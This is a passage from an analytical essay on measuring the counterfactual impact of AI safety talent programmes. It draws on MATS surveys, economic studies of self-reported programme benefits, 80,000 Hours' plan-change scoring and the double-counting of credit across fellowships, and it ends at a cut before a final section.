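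In the same survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. With the 78%, these add up to 102%, which is more than rounding can explain, so some people chose more than one answer if all three figures have the same base. The free-text section shows that respondents could do this. One alumnus, who had organized two conferences, indicated that probably neither would have happened without MATS, that MATS sped the outcome up by less than six months, and that it sped it up by more than six months, though the answers may refer to different conferences. A reader can't convert such replies into years of work without deciding which answer to believe.

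MATS also asked a weaker question about jobs. It asked alumni who had got past a first interview whether the programme had contributed to their progress, and only 8% said it had contributed nothing. A programme can contribute to a job that the person would have got anyway, so the 8% can't be used to estimate c.

MATS got more useful answers when it asked its winter 2023–24 scholars what they would most likely be doing that winter if MATS did not exist. It asked them at the start of the programme, before they knew how things would turn out.

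| Most likely alternative | Share of scholars |
|---|---|
| Independent alignment research without a mentor | 24% |
| Working at a tech company outside alignment | 21% |
| Independent alignment research with a mentor | 13% |
| Taking classes | 13% |

Up to 37% of scholars expected that they would be doing alignment research even without MATS, mostly unsupervised. (MATS described the question in one place as allowing several answers, so the true share may be a little lower.) For these scholars, the programme changed the quality of their research more than their field. Another scholar expected to be at the Astra Fellowship, a similar programme in the same city, or doing PhD research if Astra didn't exist either. "Without MATS" could therefore mean a world in which the other fellowships continue or one in which none of them exists. MATS looks more important in the second, but the first is the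 right comparison for a donor deciding whether to fund MATS.

The question covered only one winter, which is its main weakness. Someone who expected to spend it writing software might still have moved into AI safety the following year.

The baseline also includes what the mentors would have done without the programme. MATS asked its mentors how they would otherwise have spent the winter, and 74% of those who answered said that mentoring took time from the same projects they worked on outside the programme. This lost research doesn't appear in the budget because MATS mentors volunteer. An estimate that counts the fellows' new work but leaves out the mentors' lost work is therefore incomplete.

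### Would they have come for nothing?

In the 2024 survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part in MATS without any stipend. Thomas-Walters considered this possibly the most significant finding in the report. She argued that people willing to do a research fellowship unpaid are the most likely to have reached alignment research without the programme, so MATS may be crediting its training with results that come from whom it admits.

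The 30% figure supports her less than it seems to. Someone may accept no pay because they would enter the field regardless, or because they expect the programme to change their career and think that is worth going unpaid. Both would say they would attend without a stipend, but only the first would expect to end up in the field without the programme. Practical circumstances also affect the answer. When MATS followed up an earlier survey, in which 35% of alumni said they would have come for free, some of them mentioned savings, jobs to return to, and the housing, office space and food that the programme provided.

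MATS also warned that these alumni were answering with hindsight, knowing how valuable the programme had been for them, and that it could never survey people who stayed away because the stipend was too low. It used the answers in deciding to cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour, which it said paid for about 18 more scholars. They were better suited to that decision than to estimating c, since they show little beyond the fact that many alumni were strongly motivated.

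### A programme that aims to speed people up

Ryan Kidd replied to Thomas-Walters that MATS's main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible. It does not set out "to be entirely counterfactual for getting people hired", so it deliberately picks the strongest applicants. He added that these applicants would presumably take a better option if they had one. MATS pays modestly and is less prestigious than a full-time offer from a group such as Redwood Research or the UK's AI Security Institute, so people who join probably don't have such an offer.

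That is a good argument against assuming that fellows would have started the same jobs on the same day. But by Kidd's own account, many of them would have started six months later. His reply therefore commits MATS to the speed-up baseline, and its alumni should count for months of extra work. Over a ten-year career, a six-month speed-up is worth 5% as much as a claim that the fellow would never have started the job.

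The percentage depends on how much time is left for safety research to matter. Kidd expects artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, within a few years. If only the next three years of research will matter, six months is 17% of that time, and a programme that speeds up people's entry into the field compares much better with one that recruits people who would never have entered it. Someone who expects slower progress should give MATS less credit for the same results. An impact report that relies on speed-ups should state the time horizon it assumes so that readers with other expectations can rescale the figure.

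A claim that the programme helped someone enter the field sooner is also easier to check than a claim that they would never have entered without it. Start dates for first jobs in the field are usually public, so an evaluator can compare those of fellows and rejected applicants, as Thomas-Walters pointed out to Kidd. The comparison seems worth making because only about a quarter of answers in the alumni survey reported a faster publication, although speed is the programme's stated aim. Publications may be a poor guide to careers, and MATS didn't report how much sooner people had found jobs.

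Selective programmes also save employers time by screening candidates, so part of what looks like a selection effect is a benefit the programme created, even if every fellow would have entered the field anyway. But the saving is probably small compared with the programme's cost. If a fellowship saves an employer 100 hours of staff time per hire at $100 an hour, it saves $10,000, about what a MATS scholar received in stipends for two months that winter. Screening could be worth much more if it led employers to hire better people, but the programme would need evidence that it did.

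### Can participants judge their own counterfactual?

In other fields, economists have tested participants' answers about what would have happened without a programme by comparing them with the results of randomized experiments. These experiments give a reliable baseline because chance alone decides who gets the programme.

*Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?* (Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, 2005) made the largest comparison, using data from the Job Training Partnership Act, which provided most US federal job training for disadvantaged people in the 1980s and 1990s. It compared participants' answers to a question about whether the programme had helped them get a job or do better at work with the programme's measured effects. Evaluators had randomly assigned 20,601 applicants at 16 sites, about two-thirds to a group that could enter the programme and the rest to a control group that could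 not. Around 80% responded to a survey about 18 months later.

| Group | Said the programme helped | Measured effect on earnings over 18 months | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult women | 65% | +$751 | $236 |
| Adult men | 63% | +$538 | $379 |
| Young women | 72% | −$45 | $295 |
| Young men | 67% | −$777 | $463 |

Young women rated the programme most favourably, though it had no measurable effect on their earnings. Young men gave the second most favourable ratings, though if anything the programme lowered their earnings. With only four groups, this ordering could easily be chance. The gap between perceived and estimated benefit is harder to dismiss. On one reasonable assumption, Smith and colleagues calculated that the programme improved the employment of at most a few percent of people, yet well over half of every group said it had helped. Even among participants who had earned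 nothing in the 18 months, more than half gave a positive answer.

Participants were more likely to credit the programme if they had received an expensive service such as classroom training, had a job, or earned more than before. Smith and colleagues concluded that people avoid the difficult work of imagining what would have happened without the programme and rely on simpler signs that it worked. Comparing earnings before and after is especially misleading in job training, because people tend to sign up when their earnings are unusually low and many would have recovered anyway. Similarly, fellowship applicants usually apply when they are already trying to change careers.

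Faulty memory can add to the error. Smith and colleagues describe a 1984 experiment in which the psychologists Michael Conway and Michael Ross randomly assigned students to a study skills class or a waiting list. The class had no effect on grades, but students who took it reported more improvement than those on the waiting list, mainly because they remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time. A programme that asks fellows at the end how much they have improved risks the same mistake, which it can avoid by having them rate their skills on the first day.

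Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of the effect on each kind of participant were imprecise, which would weaken any correlation with the answers, and that participants may have valued benefits that don't show up in earnings within 18 months. In *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*, Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2021) repeated the comparison with two more randomized programmes. They again found essentially no relationship in one, but they found a modest positive relationship in the other, a welfare programme in Connecticut, and suspect that better wording of the question helped. The method may therefore be improvable, though they saw little reason for confidence in the questions that evaluators currently use.

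An experiment in Nigeria is closer to a fellowship, because it involved ambitious people who had applied to a selective competition. The organizers randomly assigned US$34 million in grants, about $50,000 to each winner. McKenzie, in *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship*, tracked applicants for five years and found that winning made a firm over 20 percentage points more likely to have ten or more workers.

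In *Can business owners form accurate counterfactuals?*, McKenzie (2016) then asked both winners and losers to imagine the opposite result. They estimated the percentage chance that they would be running a firm, how many people it would employ and its monthly sales. McKenzie could check their answers against what had happened to the other group.

| Who answered | Effect of winning on the chance of running a firm | Effect of winning on the firm's size |
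|---|---|---|
| Winners | Overestimated | Overestimated |
| Losers | Roughly right | Greatly overestimated |

The winners thought they would have done worse without the grant than similar people who didn't receive it actually did. A fellow who says "I would not be in this field otherwise" may be making the same mistake. The losers were roughly right about how likely they would have been to run a firm if they had won, but McKenzie cautions that the true effect was close to the largest possible, so they had little room to overestimate it.

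Applicants who did not win a grant had no reason to be grateful, but they still greatly exaggerated how much it would have helped their firms grow. Gratitude and the wish to please can't fully explain the exaggeration, so making a fellowship survey anonymous, or having an outsider run it, would remove only part of the bias.

Self-reports that are too high may also be unreliable for comparing groups. They would still identify the cohort that benefited most if every alumnus overstated the programme's effect by the same factor. But McKenzie found that the owners' expectations couldn't correctly rank which groups gained most from winning, and the job training study found little relationship between answers and effects across its groups. A fellowship that expands whichever track gets the best counterfactual answers may therefore expand the wrong one.

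It is uncertain how much of this carries over to AI safety. Fellows are better placed than the job trainees in some ways, because many have applied to the same few employers before and know whether they were turned down. Entering a field is also easier to imagine than a firm's monthly sales. But by the time most fellows are surveyed, the alternative they are asked about is years in the past, and choosing an answer like "possibly" takes less thought than giving the percentages McKenzie requested. The direction of the error probably carries over, since it appeared both in a programme with small effects and in one with large effects, but its size probably does not. These studies therefore do not justify dividing every fellowship's self-reported figure by, say, three.

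### What one added person costs

The choice of baseline has a large effect on the estimated cost per person added to the field. An invented fellowship spends $3 million on 60 fellows, 48 of whom are later working in the field. Of those 48, 36 say they would not be there without the fellowship, which implies a cost of about $83,000 per person added. However, 60% of near-miss applicants got into the field without the fellowship. At that rate, 36 of the 60 fellows would have got there anyway, so the fellowship added 48 − 36 = 12 people, at $250,000 each. (The number 36 appears twice by coincidence.) Employers also report that they could have filled half of those 12 roles equally well with someone else. Excluding those roles leaves 6 people, at $500,000 each.

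| Method | People added | Cost per added person |
|---|---|---|
| Count every alumnus in the field | 48 | $62,500 |
| Count those who say they needed the fellowship | 36 | about $83,000 |
| Compare with near-miss applicants | 12 | $250,000 |
| Compare, and subtract roles others would have filled | 6 | $500,000 |

All four rows describe the same fellowship. A donor who could add a person to the field elsewhere for $200,000 would fund it based on either of the first two rows, but not based on either of the last two.

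The comparison with near-miss applicants is the better basis, but it is very imprecise with so few people. If the fellowship looked up 60 near-miss applicants, the 20-point difference in placement would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 36 points. That corresponds to between 2 and 22 added people, at a cost of between about $1.25 million and $139,000 each before accounting for replacement. Even the lower figure is well above the survey-based estimate of $83,000.

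The estimate of 12 could also be wrong for reasons that a larger sample wouldn't fix. Near-miss applicants are probably a little weaker than the average fellow, so the fellows' chances without the programme were probably above 60%. If so, the fellowship added fewer than 12. Some near-miss applicants may also have attended another fellowship, which would make 60% too high as a measure of what happens to people with no training. But 60% is still the right figure for a donor who wants to know what would happen if this fellowship closed and the others stayed open.

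Fellows and near-miss applicants may also compete for the same jobs. When a fellow takes a post that a near-miss applicant would otherwise have filled, the fellows' placement rate rises and the near-miss applicants' rate falls, so the comparison counts the post twice even though the field has gained nobody. Of the steps in the example, only asking employers about the runner-up would detect this.

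If the near-miss applicants are only arriving later, the fellowship paid for earlier starts rather than whole careers. Suppose all 12 missing people would have arrived within two years, after one year on average. The fellowship then bought 12 extra years of work at $250,000 each. If they would never have arrived and each fellow stays for five years, it bought 60 years at $50,000 each. A single comparison, made when the difference was 12 people, could not distinguish between these cases.

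## How career advisers count changed plans

A fellowship has records of who attended and when they finished, but a career adviser's influence is harder to trace. Someone may read the adviser's articles for years, have one phone call, talk to friends who read the same articles, and then change jobs. Advisers therefore count plan changes, meaning career changes that they consider at least partly due to their help. Someone who usually works for the adviser has to judge how likely each change was to happen anyway and how much good it will do.

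80,000 Hours has the longest public record of such judgements. It offers free articles, a podcast, a job board and one-on-one calls, and is part of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good. It has replaced its main measure of impact more than once and has written frankly about what was wrong with the old ones.

### A shift of 20 percentage points

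80,000 Hours' *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* gives an early count of 107 "significant plan changes" by December 2013. A change qualified if the person said 80,000 Hours had shifted their confidence in a cause, mission or next step by at least 20 percentage points, and staff could identify the information that caused the shift. Someone who went from 55% to 75% in favour of medical school over law school after reading an article would just qualify, even though medicine was already their first choice.

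80,000 Hours staff found 58 of the 107 changed plans through a survey, 20 through an evaluation of their coaching, 19 through a blog post and 10 from their own knowledge. They wrote accounts of ten chosen at random and asked each person to correct theirs. This would catch factual errors, but the people checking the accounts had already credited 80,000 Hours, and about a quarter of the 107 knew the staff personally. 80,000 Hours said the count was more likely to overstate its influence than to understate it. It hoped to outsource the evaluation and perhaps run a randomized trial of its coaching.

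A plain count gives full credit for every change that qualifies. Of the 107 people, 39 were pursuing high-paying careers to donate. They expected to give £2.5 million over three years and attributed £700,000 of it, or 28%, to 80,000 Hours, yet each of them counted as one whole plan change.

80,000 Hours put its total costs at £370,000, or about £3,500 per changed plan. It had spent £147,000, and it estimated that its staff could have donated £233,000 if they had taken well-paid jobs instead, or about £18,000 for each of their 13 years of work. These two figures add up to £380,000, but the discrepancy hardly affects the cost per change. A reader who thought the staff could have done more good than those donations in other jobs would get a higher cost per change from the same count.

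### One, ten, a hundred or a thousand points

A plain count also gives a reader who becomes more interested in medical school the same weight as one who founds a research group. To fix this, 80,000 Hours began weighting the changes and called the total "impact-adjusted significant plan changes", or IASPC. Staff gave each change 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 points, depending on how likely it was to happen anyway and how much it increased the person's impact. In an appendix to its review of 2018, 80,000 Hours described typical cases and proposed new weights it considered more accurate.

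| Rating | Typical case | Recorded 2013–2018 | Revised weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pledging to give part of one's income to charity because of 80,000 Hours | 1,986 | 0.7 |
| 10 | Starting graduate school with the aim of working on AI safety | 133 | 10 |
| 100 | Becoming an AI strategy researcher at OpenAI or an Oxford institute | 20 | 150 |
| 1,000 | As for 100, but with about ten times the impact | 1 | 2,000 |

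Staff learned of most changes through surveys and follow-ups with people they had advised. They skimmed the website survey responses for changes that might score ten, then used a random sample of the rest to estimate how many scored one. For the most valuable cases, they interviewed the person, wrote a case study, and usually asked donors and organizations in the field what the change was worth. If someone had moved into AI safety research, for example, staff would ask a couple of researchers to guess that person's potential.

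Each rating combines several judgements. 80,000 Hours said in the review that its reduction for what would have happened anyway could be 80% or more in one case and 20% or less in another. Two people in identical jobs could therefore be rated fourfold apart because of staff opinions about their alternatives. The staff then had to fit the result into one of four categories. If they were unsure whether to give 10 or 100 points, their choice changed the total by 90 points, as much as 90 people taking a pledge.

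By the end of 2018 the total was 5,981 points. The single change rated 1,000 made up 17% of this, and that change and those rated 100 together made up about half. Under the revised weights, the single change made up 28% of the total, and the top two categories made up about 70%. Roughly twenty judgements therefore determined most of the revised total, and nearly 2,000 changes rated 1 made up less than a fifth of it.

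80,000 Hours estimated that the 267 people it advised from 2014 to 2016 had produced 570 points, or about one point per hour of advising. It inferred this total from only four people, each rated 100, by assuming that changes with that rating made up 70% of all points (400 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 570). If staff had rated one of the four a 10 instead, the same method would have given about 430.

A single case could also reverse the trend. Annual points fell 23%, from 2,211 in 2017 to 1,713 in 2018, but without the 2017 change rated 1,000, they would have risen by about 30%. Staff had thought there was a 25% to 50% chance of recording another such change in 2018, so whether the organization could report growth depended largely on whether it recorded one.

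The choice of weights mattered almost as much. 80,000 Hours missed its 2018 target of 2,200 points by 487, or 22%. With the revised weights, the target became 2,130 and the shortfall 62, or 3%. Staff made this comparison when they already knew which kinds of change the year had produced. They based the new weights on estimates of what the changes were worth in donations, and they published both results along with the number of changes in each category. If an organization had published only the second result, it would have appeared to have nearly met its target, and readers would have had no way to learn of the larger shortfall.

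The count of low-rated changes depended more on how hard staff looked for them. In 2018, 80,000 Hours removed several prominent survey requests from its website because they brought in mostly low-rated changes. Completed surveys fell from 6,680 to 3,909, and the number of changes rated 1 fell by 145. 80,000 Hours thought less tracking was the main cause. That is plausible, but it makes the count of low-rated changes weak evidence of whether the advice was getting better or worse.

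Still, weighting is right in principle. If a few people really do most of the good, an unweighted count is more misleading than a weighted one, however uncertain the weights. The concentration also makes the total easier to check, because the top 21 entries account for at least half of the claimed impact. But most of the case studies were private. 80,000 Hours published a handful of examples and offered more information to donors considering gifts of over $100,000.

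### What a top change was worth in donations

When 80,000 Hours set up the ratings, it intended a change rated 100 to be worth very roughly $1 million to $10 million in donations to what is now the Long-Term Future Fund. It later asked donors and researchers how much money they would trade for getting someone into such a role several years sooner, and they typically said $1 million to $3 million. The question assumed that the person would start several years sooner, so the answers are evidence about v but not about c. The respondents also had a kind of stake, because people who have devoted their careers or donations to a field are likely to think another researcher in it is valuable.

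In its 2018 review, 80,000 Hours compared its total of about 6,000 points, equivalent to 60 changes rated 100, with spending of $3.2 million and 27 years of staff time. It reported using $45,000 and 0.45 staff years per 100 points. Dividing $3.2 million by 60 gives about $53,000. The $45,000 figure fits the total under the revised weights, so the dollar and staff-time figures seem to use different point totals. If each of the 60 changes was worth $1 million to $3 million, a donor who looked only at the money spent would conclude that 80,000 Hours had returned roughly 20 to 60 times its spending.

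80,000 Hours made a smaller claim. It thought a typical change rated 100 added at least a year of work about as effective as its own staff's. Each change had used 0.45 staff years, so the work gained was more than double the staff time used. The two results agree if staff time is valued at the same rate as the work it produced. If a year of such work is worth $1 million, 0.45 staff years cost $450,000. Adding about $50,000 in spending brings the cost to $500,000, half the value of the change.

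Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which funds 80,000 Hours, followed up some of the top changes and estimated that the review had overstated the impact of the tracked changes by a factor of two. An error of that size would eliminate nearly all the surplus from a twofold return. However, the twofold figure left out changes that nobody had reported and changes that earlier work would still produce. 80,000 Hours expected its website and community to generate about 1,000 points a year even if it cut back dramatically.

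The dollar values look doubtful when added up. Sixty changes at $1 million to $3 million each come to between $60 million and $180 million, while the Long-Term Future Fund had given away just under $35 million in total. The changes may have done more good than all of the fund's grants, but people asked to value one hire in donations are probably thinking of what the fund would do with its next million. A fund that received $100 million would have to spend much of it on weaker projects. 80,000 Hours listed such diminishing returns among the method's problems, said it knew of significant reasons the figures might be too high, and encouraged donors to make their own assessments.

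80,000 Hours also had an argument that did not depend on past results. In an earlier post, it said that most of the value of a donation lay in the chance that the organization would grow 10 or 100 times larger, so asking whether it had justified its costs was like asking whether Google was profitable in 2000. It added that it was already "profitable" in the sense that each year's impact justified that year's costs. The argument about growth is reasonable for a young organization, but any start-up can make it, so it doesn't help donors tell good start-ups from bad ones.

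### Faults it found in its own scoring

*Our mistakes*, a public list that 80,000 Hours maintained until early 2023, includes several faults in these measures. The most basic was that the standards for each rating were not clear enough, so staff sometimes rated similar changes differently. The case studies were also often unclear and sounded more optimistic than staff intended.

80,000 Hours also said that it had not properly accounted for what people give up when it persuades them to enter a field early. Someone who enters two years early loses whatever they would have learned in those two years, which 80,000 Hours calls career capital. Suppose that person would otherwise have spent two years at a technology company and become 10% more productive for the next ten years. Entering at once gives 12 years of ordinary work, while waiting gives ten years at 110%, equivalent to 11. The speed-up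 is therefore worth one year, but an evaluation that ignored career capital would count two.

It also called its estimates of opportunity cost, meaning what the people and money involved would otherwise have achieved, "conceptually confused" in a way that probably made it look more cost-effective than it was. It did not say by how much, but the effect could be large, since the difference between a twofold and a twentyfold return in the example above comes entirely from the value placed on staff time.

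The ratings were also hard to use as a target. For 2017, 80,000 Hours planned to triple its IASPC while concentrating on changes rated 10. But the scale did not properly capture the value of those changes, which took one to three years to appear, and the organization's planned projects were better at producing changes rated 1. 80,000 Hours dropped the target halfway through the year and decided to add ratings of 100 and 1,000. This was a sensible correction if the best changes were worth that much more. But it also meant that the organization set its 2017 target on one scale and measured the results on another, and more than 40% of the 2017 total came from the one change rated 1,000.

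One error made the results look worse: during 2018, staff gradually became stricter about what deserved a 10. They re-scored several cases when they noticed, but still thought the reported count of 38 plan changes scored 10 was about 20% too low. A consistent standard would have given about 46 to 48, close to the previous year's 50. This correction removes most of the evidence for the organization's worry that its advice might be getting less effective.

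This error shows that the staff were not rounding everything up. But the missing tens were worth only 80 to 95 points, less than a single change rated 100, so the error did little to offset those at the top of the scale. 80,000 Hours also admitted that it had put a lot of work into IASPC even though many donors did not find it useful and it often did not help staff choose between projects.

### Two measures in place of one

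In 2019, after Cotra's follow-up, 80,000 Hours spent about one person-year of full-time work designing two replacements. For "top plan changes", the few that account for most of the expected value, staff investigate each case closely. They no longer take at face value a person's claim that 80,000 Hours changed the long-term direction of their career, and they worked on a new interview template with more detailed questions about other influences and what would have happened otherwise. For "criteria-based plan changes", they check a larger number of cases against fixed criteria, which is quicker and leaves less room for staff to disagree.

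Benjamin Todd, who then ran 80,000 Hours, reported in *80,000 Hours Annual Review* (2021) 188 new criteria-based plan changes for 2020 and a net 11 new top plan changes, since staff had added 12 and removed one that no longer met the standard. He also reported that the organization had probably produced fewer plan changes in 2018 and in 2019 than in 2017, despite a higher budget, and called this disappointing.

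A couple of 80,000 Hours' largest donors received a private version of these results in November 2020, and the public got an edited one the following May. 80,000 Hours had also published its two previous reviews about five months after preparing them. When it announced the 2019 review, 80,000 Hours (2020) explained that it had waited for its largest donors to reply so that everyone else would know its funding situation before it asked for their support. This was considerate towards small donors, but it also meant that the largest donors made their funding decisions before any outsider could criticize the published estimate.

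80,000 Hours uses the top changes to derive an estimate in "discounted, impact-adjusted peak years", or DIPYs. A former head of its impact evaluation said in a forum discussion that the estimate lags by years, takes hundreds of hours to prepare and depends on judgements about which staff often disagree, sometimes with their own earlier ratings. The former head added that people may overstate the organization's role because its own staff ask the questions, and that outsiders can't read the case studies. The former head therefore preferred to weigh several kinds of evidence rather than rely on any single figure. Koehler, a member of staff, similarly said that 80,000 Hours assesses its impact using six sources, including its own user survey and two surveys run by others.

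An outside researcher raised another objection to DIPYs, which also applies to IASPC. The result depends heavily on how important the evaluator thinks each cause is, so a donor who doubts that AI is dangerous, or who thinks sending people into AI makes matters worse, could value the same plan changes at zero or less. Someone who had built a similar system for Animal Advocacy Careers, which advises people who want to help animals, reported the same difficulty. He still thought the ratings were worth keeping for internal decisions, even if outsiders reject some of them.

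### When 266 changes may mean 80

The criteria-based count avoids much of this but is easy to misread. In the 2022 user survey, 1,021 people said 80,000 Hours had increased their impact. Staff counted 266 of them as criteria-based plan changes because they had taken a different job or graduate program and said there was at least a 30% chance they would not have done so without 80,000 Hours.

Someone with a 30% chance of having needed the help had a 70% chance of making the same change without it. If all 266 were exactly at the 30% threshold, 80,000 Hours would be expected to have caused about 80 of the changes (266 × 0.3). The actual figure depends on the average chance across the group.

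| Average chance that the change needed 80,000 Hours | Expected changes caused |
|---|---|
| 30% (everyone at the threshold) | 80 |
| 50% | 133 |
| 80% | 213 |
| 100% | 266 |

The true average would be above 30% if people answered accurately, since some will have been surer than others, but they probably did not. In McKenzie's Nigerian experiment, winners who were asked for this kind of percentage exaggerated how much they had needed the grant. If everyone at the threshold reported double their true chance, the 80 would fall to 40.

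A threshold also excludes people who report a lower chance, such as 25%, though four such people would add up to one expected change. If 200 of the other 755 people had changed jobs and put the chance at 10%, they would add 20 to any of the figures in the table. 80,000 Hours could avoid both problems by adding up the probabilities. This would need no new data if the survey recorded each person's percentage, and readers could then apply their own discount for exaggeration.

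Even a correct total would not show how much the changes were worth. Staff read the responses and rated 19 as the most impressive cases of counterfactual impact, 69 as moderately impressive, and the remaining 178 as less so. A donor who believes that most of the value lies in a few people should care far more about the 19 than about the total of 266, and would want to know how staff chose those 19.

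### What 80,000 Hours reports now

80,000 Hours has given more prominence in its recent reviews to how much people use its services. The summary of its review of 2021 and 2022 led with growth in listening time, clicks on job advertisements and advising calls. *80,000 Hours review: 2023 to mid-2025* (80,000 Hours, 2025) reported 578,733 hours of engagement with the organization's content in 2024, up 30% in two years, and 1,317 advising calls with an average usefulness rating of 6.03 out of 7. None of that review's tables gives a count of top or criteria-based plan changes.

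Staff can measure engagement quickly and without much argument, but it comes before any career change. It may also depend on the marketing budget. In a discussion of its 2023 results, 80,000 Hours said that marketing spending seemed to be the best predictor of changes in the time people spent on its website. Its 2024 total leaves out most of the engagement that came directly from paid marketing. A commenter on the summary that 80,000 Hours (2025) posted on a forum calculated that the organization spent $14.90 per hour of engagement in 2022 and $18.00 in 2024. The costs include advising and the job board, but the hours exclude time spent using them, so the rise doesn't prove that the content became less efficient.

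Two of 80,000 Hours' programmes count jobs. The organization knows of 142 people who found opportunities, including volunteer projects and grants, through its job board in 2024, and it thinks the true number could be up to three times higher. The count does not subtract people who would have seen the same advertisement elsewhere.

80,000 Hours' other programme, sourcing, sends employers lists of candidates. It carried out 491 searches from 2023 to mid-2025 and knows of 24 placements in which the search had "some search-counterfactual effect". In the 15 cases from 2025 where the employer had not been considering the person it hired, 80,000 Hours said that the role "otherwise likely wouldn't have been filled". The evidence shows only that this person would not have got the job without the search, and the employer might have hired someone else.

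80,000 Hours considered not publishing a review for this period because it was not raising money. It published a shorter one instead and warned, as few organizations in its position would, that the brevity made the review more positive than it would otherwise be, partly because problems are harder to write about clearly. Publishing less when it was not fundraising fits Ryan Kidd's suspicion that organizations with secure funding have less reason to publish evaluations.

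The most useful recent evaluation by 80,000 Hours was of its advertising, and it led to a cut. 80,000 Hours (2023) reported spending $2.65 million on marketing in 2022, when 167,000 people joined its newsletter, compared with 30,000 the year before. It did not yet know how many of them would change careers, since that takes about two years on average, but its internal calculations suggested that the spending was worthwhile even after allowing for less interested readers. Part of the evidence came from a small set of social media advertisements run in 2017. Eighteen months later, 70 people who had found 80,000 Hours through them said that their career plans had changed as a result, and at least one had moved into a career that the staff were especially excited about. Counting only the top changes, rather than every changed plan, might therefore reduce the advertisements' successes from 70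 to one.

In February 2025, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended another $2.7 million for 80,000 Hours' marketing, according to Good Ventures' *80,000 Hours — Marketing (2025)*. By a few months later, 80,000 Hours had spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships in two and a half years, and it said the results had met or exceeded expectations on average. But an internal analysis then suggested that attracting especially promising users through the advertisements cost more than it wanted. It cut its marketing budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million and moved towards making its own videos.

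80,000 Hours published the conclusion of that analysis without the figures, so outsiders can't check it. But the conclusion is easier to believe than most self-assessments because it went against the interests of the people who reached it. They had publicly defended the programme and had recently received money for it. The conclusion also suggests the organization's private estimates can be stricter than its published measures, since subscriber numbers were still rising when staff decided the advertisements weren't worth the price.

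80,000 Hours has since hired someone to work full time on understanding the impact of its programmes. In 2025 the organization narrowed its focus to helping people make the arrival of artificial general intelligence go well. Koehler described this goal as its new proxy for doing good, replacing career changes in any cause. The narrower goal makes it easier to decide what counts as a success, but donors can treat the new counts as a measure of impact only if they share the organization's view of AI.

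## Dividing credit when several organizations contributed

A student joins an AI safety reading group at her university. She later has a call with a career adviser, who suggests a fellowship. The fellowship accepts her, and a research group hires her afterwards. The reading group mentions her in its next grant application, the adviser records a plan change, and the fellowship counts her in its placement rate. A donor who reads all three reports sees three successes, although the field has gained at most one researcher.

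This student is hypothetical, but real careers look much like hers. *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, describes someone who found 80,000 Hours online before university and joined the effective altruism group at Oxford. They did the ERA fellowship after someone in the group suggested it, then another at GovAI, which researches AI governance. The founder of Apollo Research has said that it would not exist without MATS, but he also had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund the year before he joined MATS. If he needed that grant too, the fund could also claim that Apollo would not exist without it.

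In 2023 the grantmaker's team asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, which four influences had mattered most to their careers. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours, and 60% named at least one organization or programme that the team funded. The team ran the survey partly to evaluate its own grants, so it had a stake in the answers, though it didn't give people a list to choose from. Letting people name several influences is the right way to find overlap, but the published table counts each influence separately, so it doesn't show how many people named two of the team's grantees.

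### How much the fellowships overlap

The best public evidence comes from Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which reviewed the profiles of 647 people at nine fellowships. It found that 139 of them (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship.

| Fellowship | Alumni | Did another before | Did another after | Did another at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% | 21.5% |
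| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% | 20.6% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% | 20.3% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% | 29.8% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% | 32.3% |

Of 647 fellowship alumni, 80 had done another fellowship before and 72 did one after. If every programme reported each of its alumni once, the reports would contain at least 799 entries, nearly a quarter more than the number of people. A fifth of ERA's alumni went on to another fellowship, so ERA's successes are especially likely to appear in another programme's report too. GovAI named Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute among its alumni's destinations in its annual report for 2025. Clay found 13 people who had moved between GovAI and ERA, and both programmes could truthfully list any of them.

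The real overlap is probably larger. Clay could find only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and thinks people are less likely to mention less competitive programmes. The table also seems to miss some cases. It lists only four of the 12 alumni of IAPS, a policy fellowship, as having done another fellowship, yet Clay counted nine moves between IAPS and GovAI. The data also cover only fellowships and similar programmes, so they leave out most of what happened to the student before she applied to one.

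A second fellowship can be useful because, as one commenter pointed out, some people may need six months of funding and mentorship to change careers where others need three. In that case, each programme supplied half of what the person needed, but counting alumni credits both with a full success.

### Can each organization claim the whole?

Joey Savoie of Charity Science, which helped people start new charities, argued in 2018 that effective altruist organizations were counting the same impact two, three or four times. He compared them to the World Health Organization in the 1990s, where separate groups estimated the deaths from different diseases. A staff member added up the figures for the four biggest causes of death in one poor country and got more than the country's total deaths. Colleagues largely dismissed the problem, and only a project outside the organization produced consistent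 figures.

Savoie's main example was a donor who discovers effective altruism through one organization, signs pledges with two others and gives $1,000 to a charity on the advice of a fourth. If each organization spent $500 on programmes that reached this donor, each can report that it turned one dollar into two, although together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000. Savoie noted that this can happen even if everyone is honest and careful, and that his own organization could also claim too much credit.

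A critic who had evaluated policy groups at Founders Pledge, which advises donors, replied that the individual claims could all be true. Suppose the student would not have entered the field if any one of the reading group, the adviser or the fellowship had been missing. Each then has a counterfactual impact of one researcher, because without it there would be one researcher fewer. But if all three had been missing, there would still be only one researcher fewer. It is a mistake to add the claims up, because each compares the real world with a different imagined one.

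The critic is right about the logic, but true claims can still mislead the people who act on them. Another participant in the discussion imagined two donors with $600 each. A third person would give $1,000 to an excellent charity, but only if one organization introduced him to the idea and a second one persuaded him. Each donor, assuming the other will give, correctly expects $600 to raise $1,000. So they fund one organization each, and the charity gets $1,000 instead of the $1,200 it would have received if they had given to it directly. The critic accepted this point, so little disagreement about the facts remains. Savoie's warning applies mainly to donors who decide separately, as most AI safety donors do.

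### The claim of 30%

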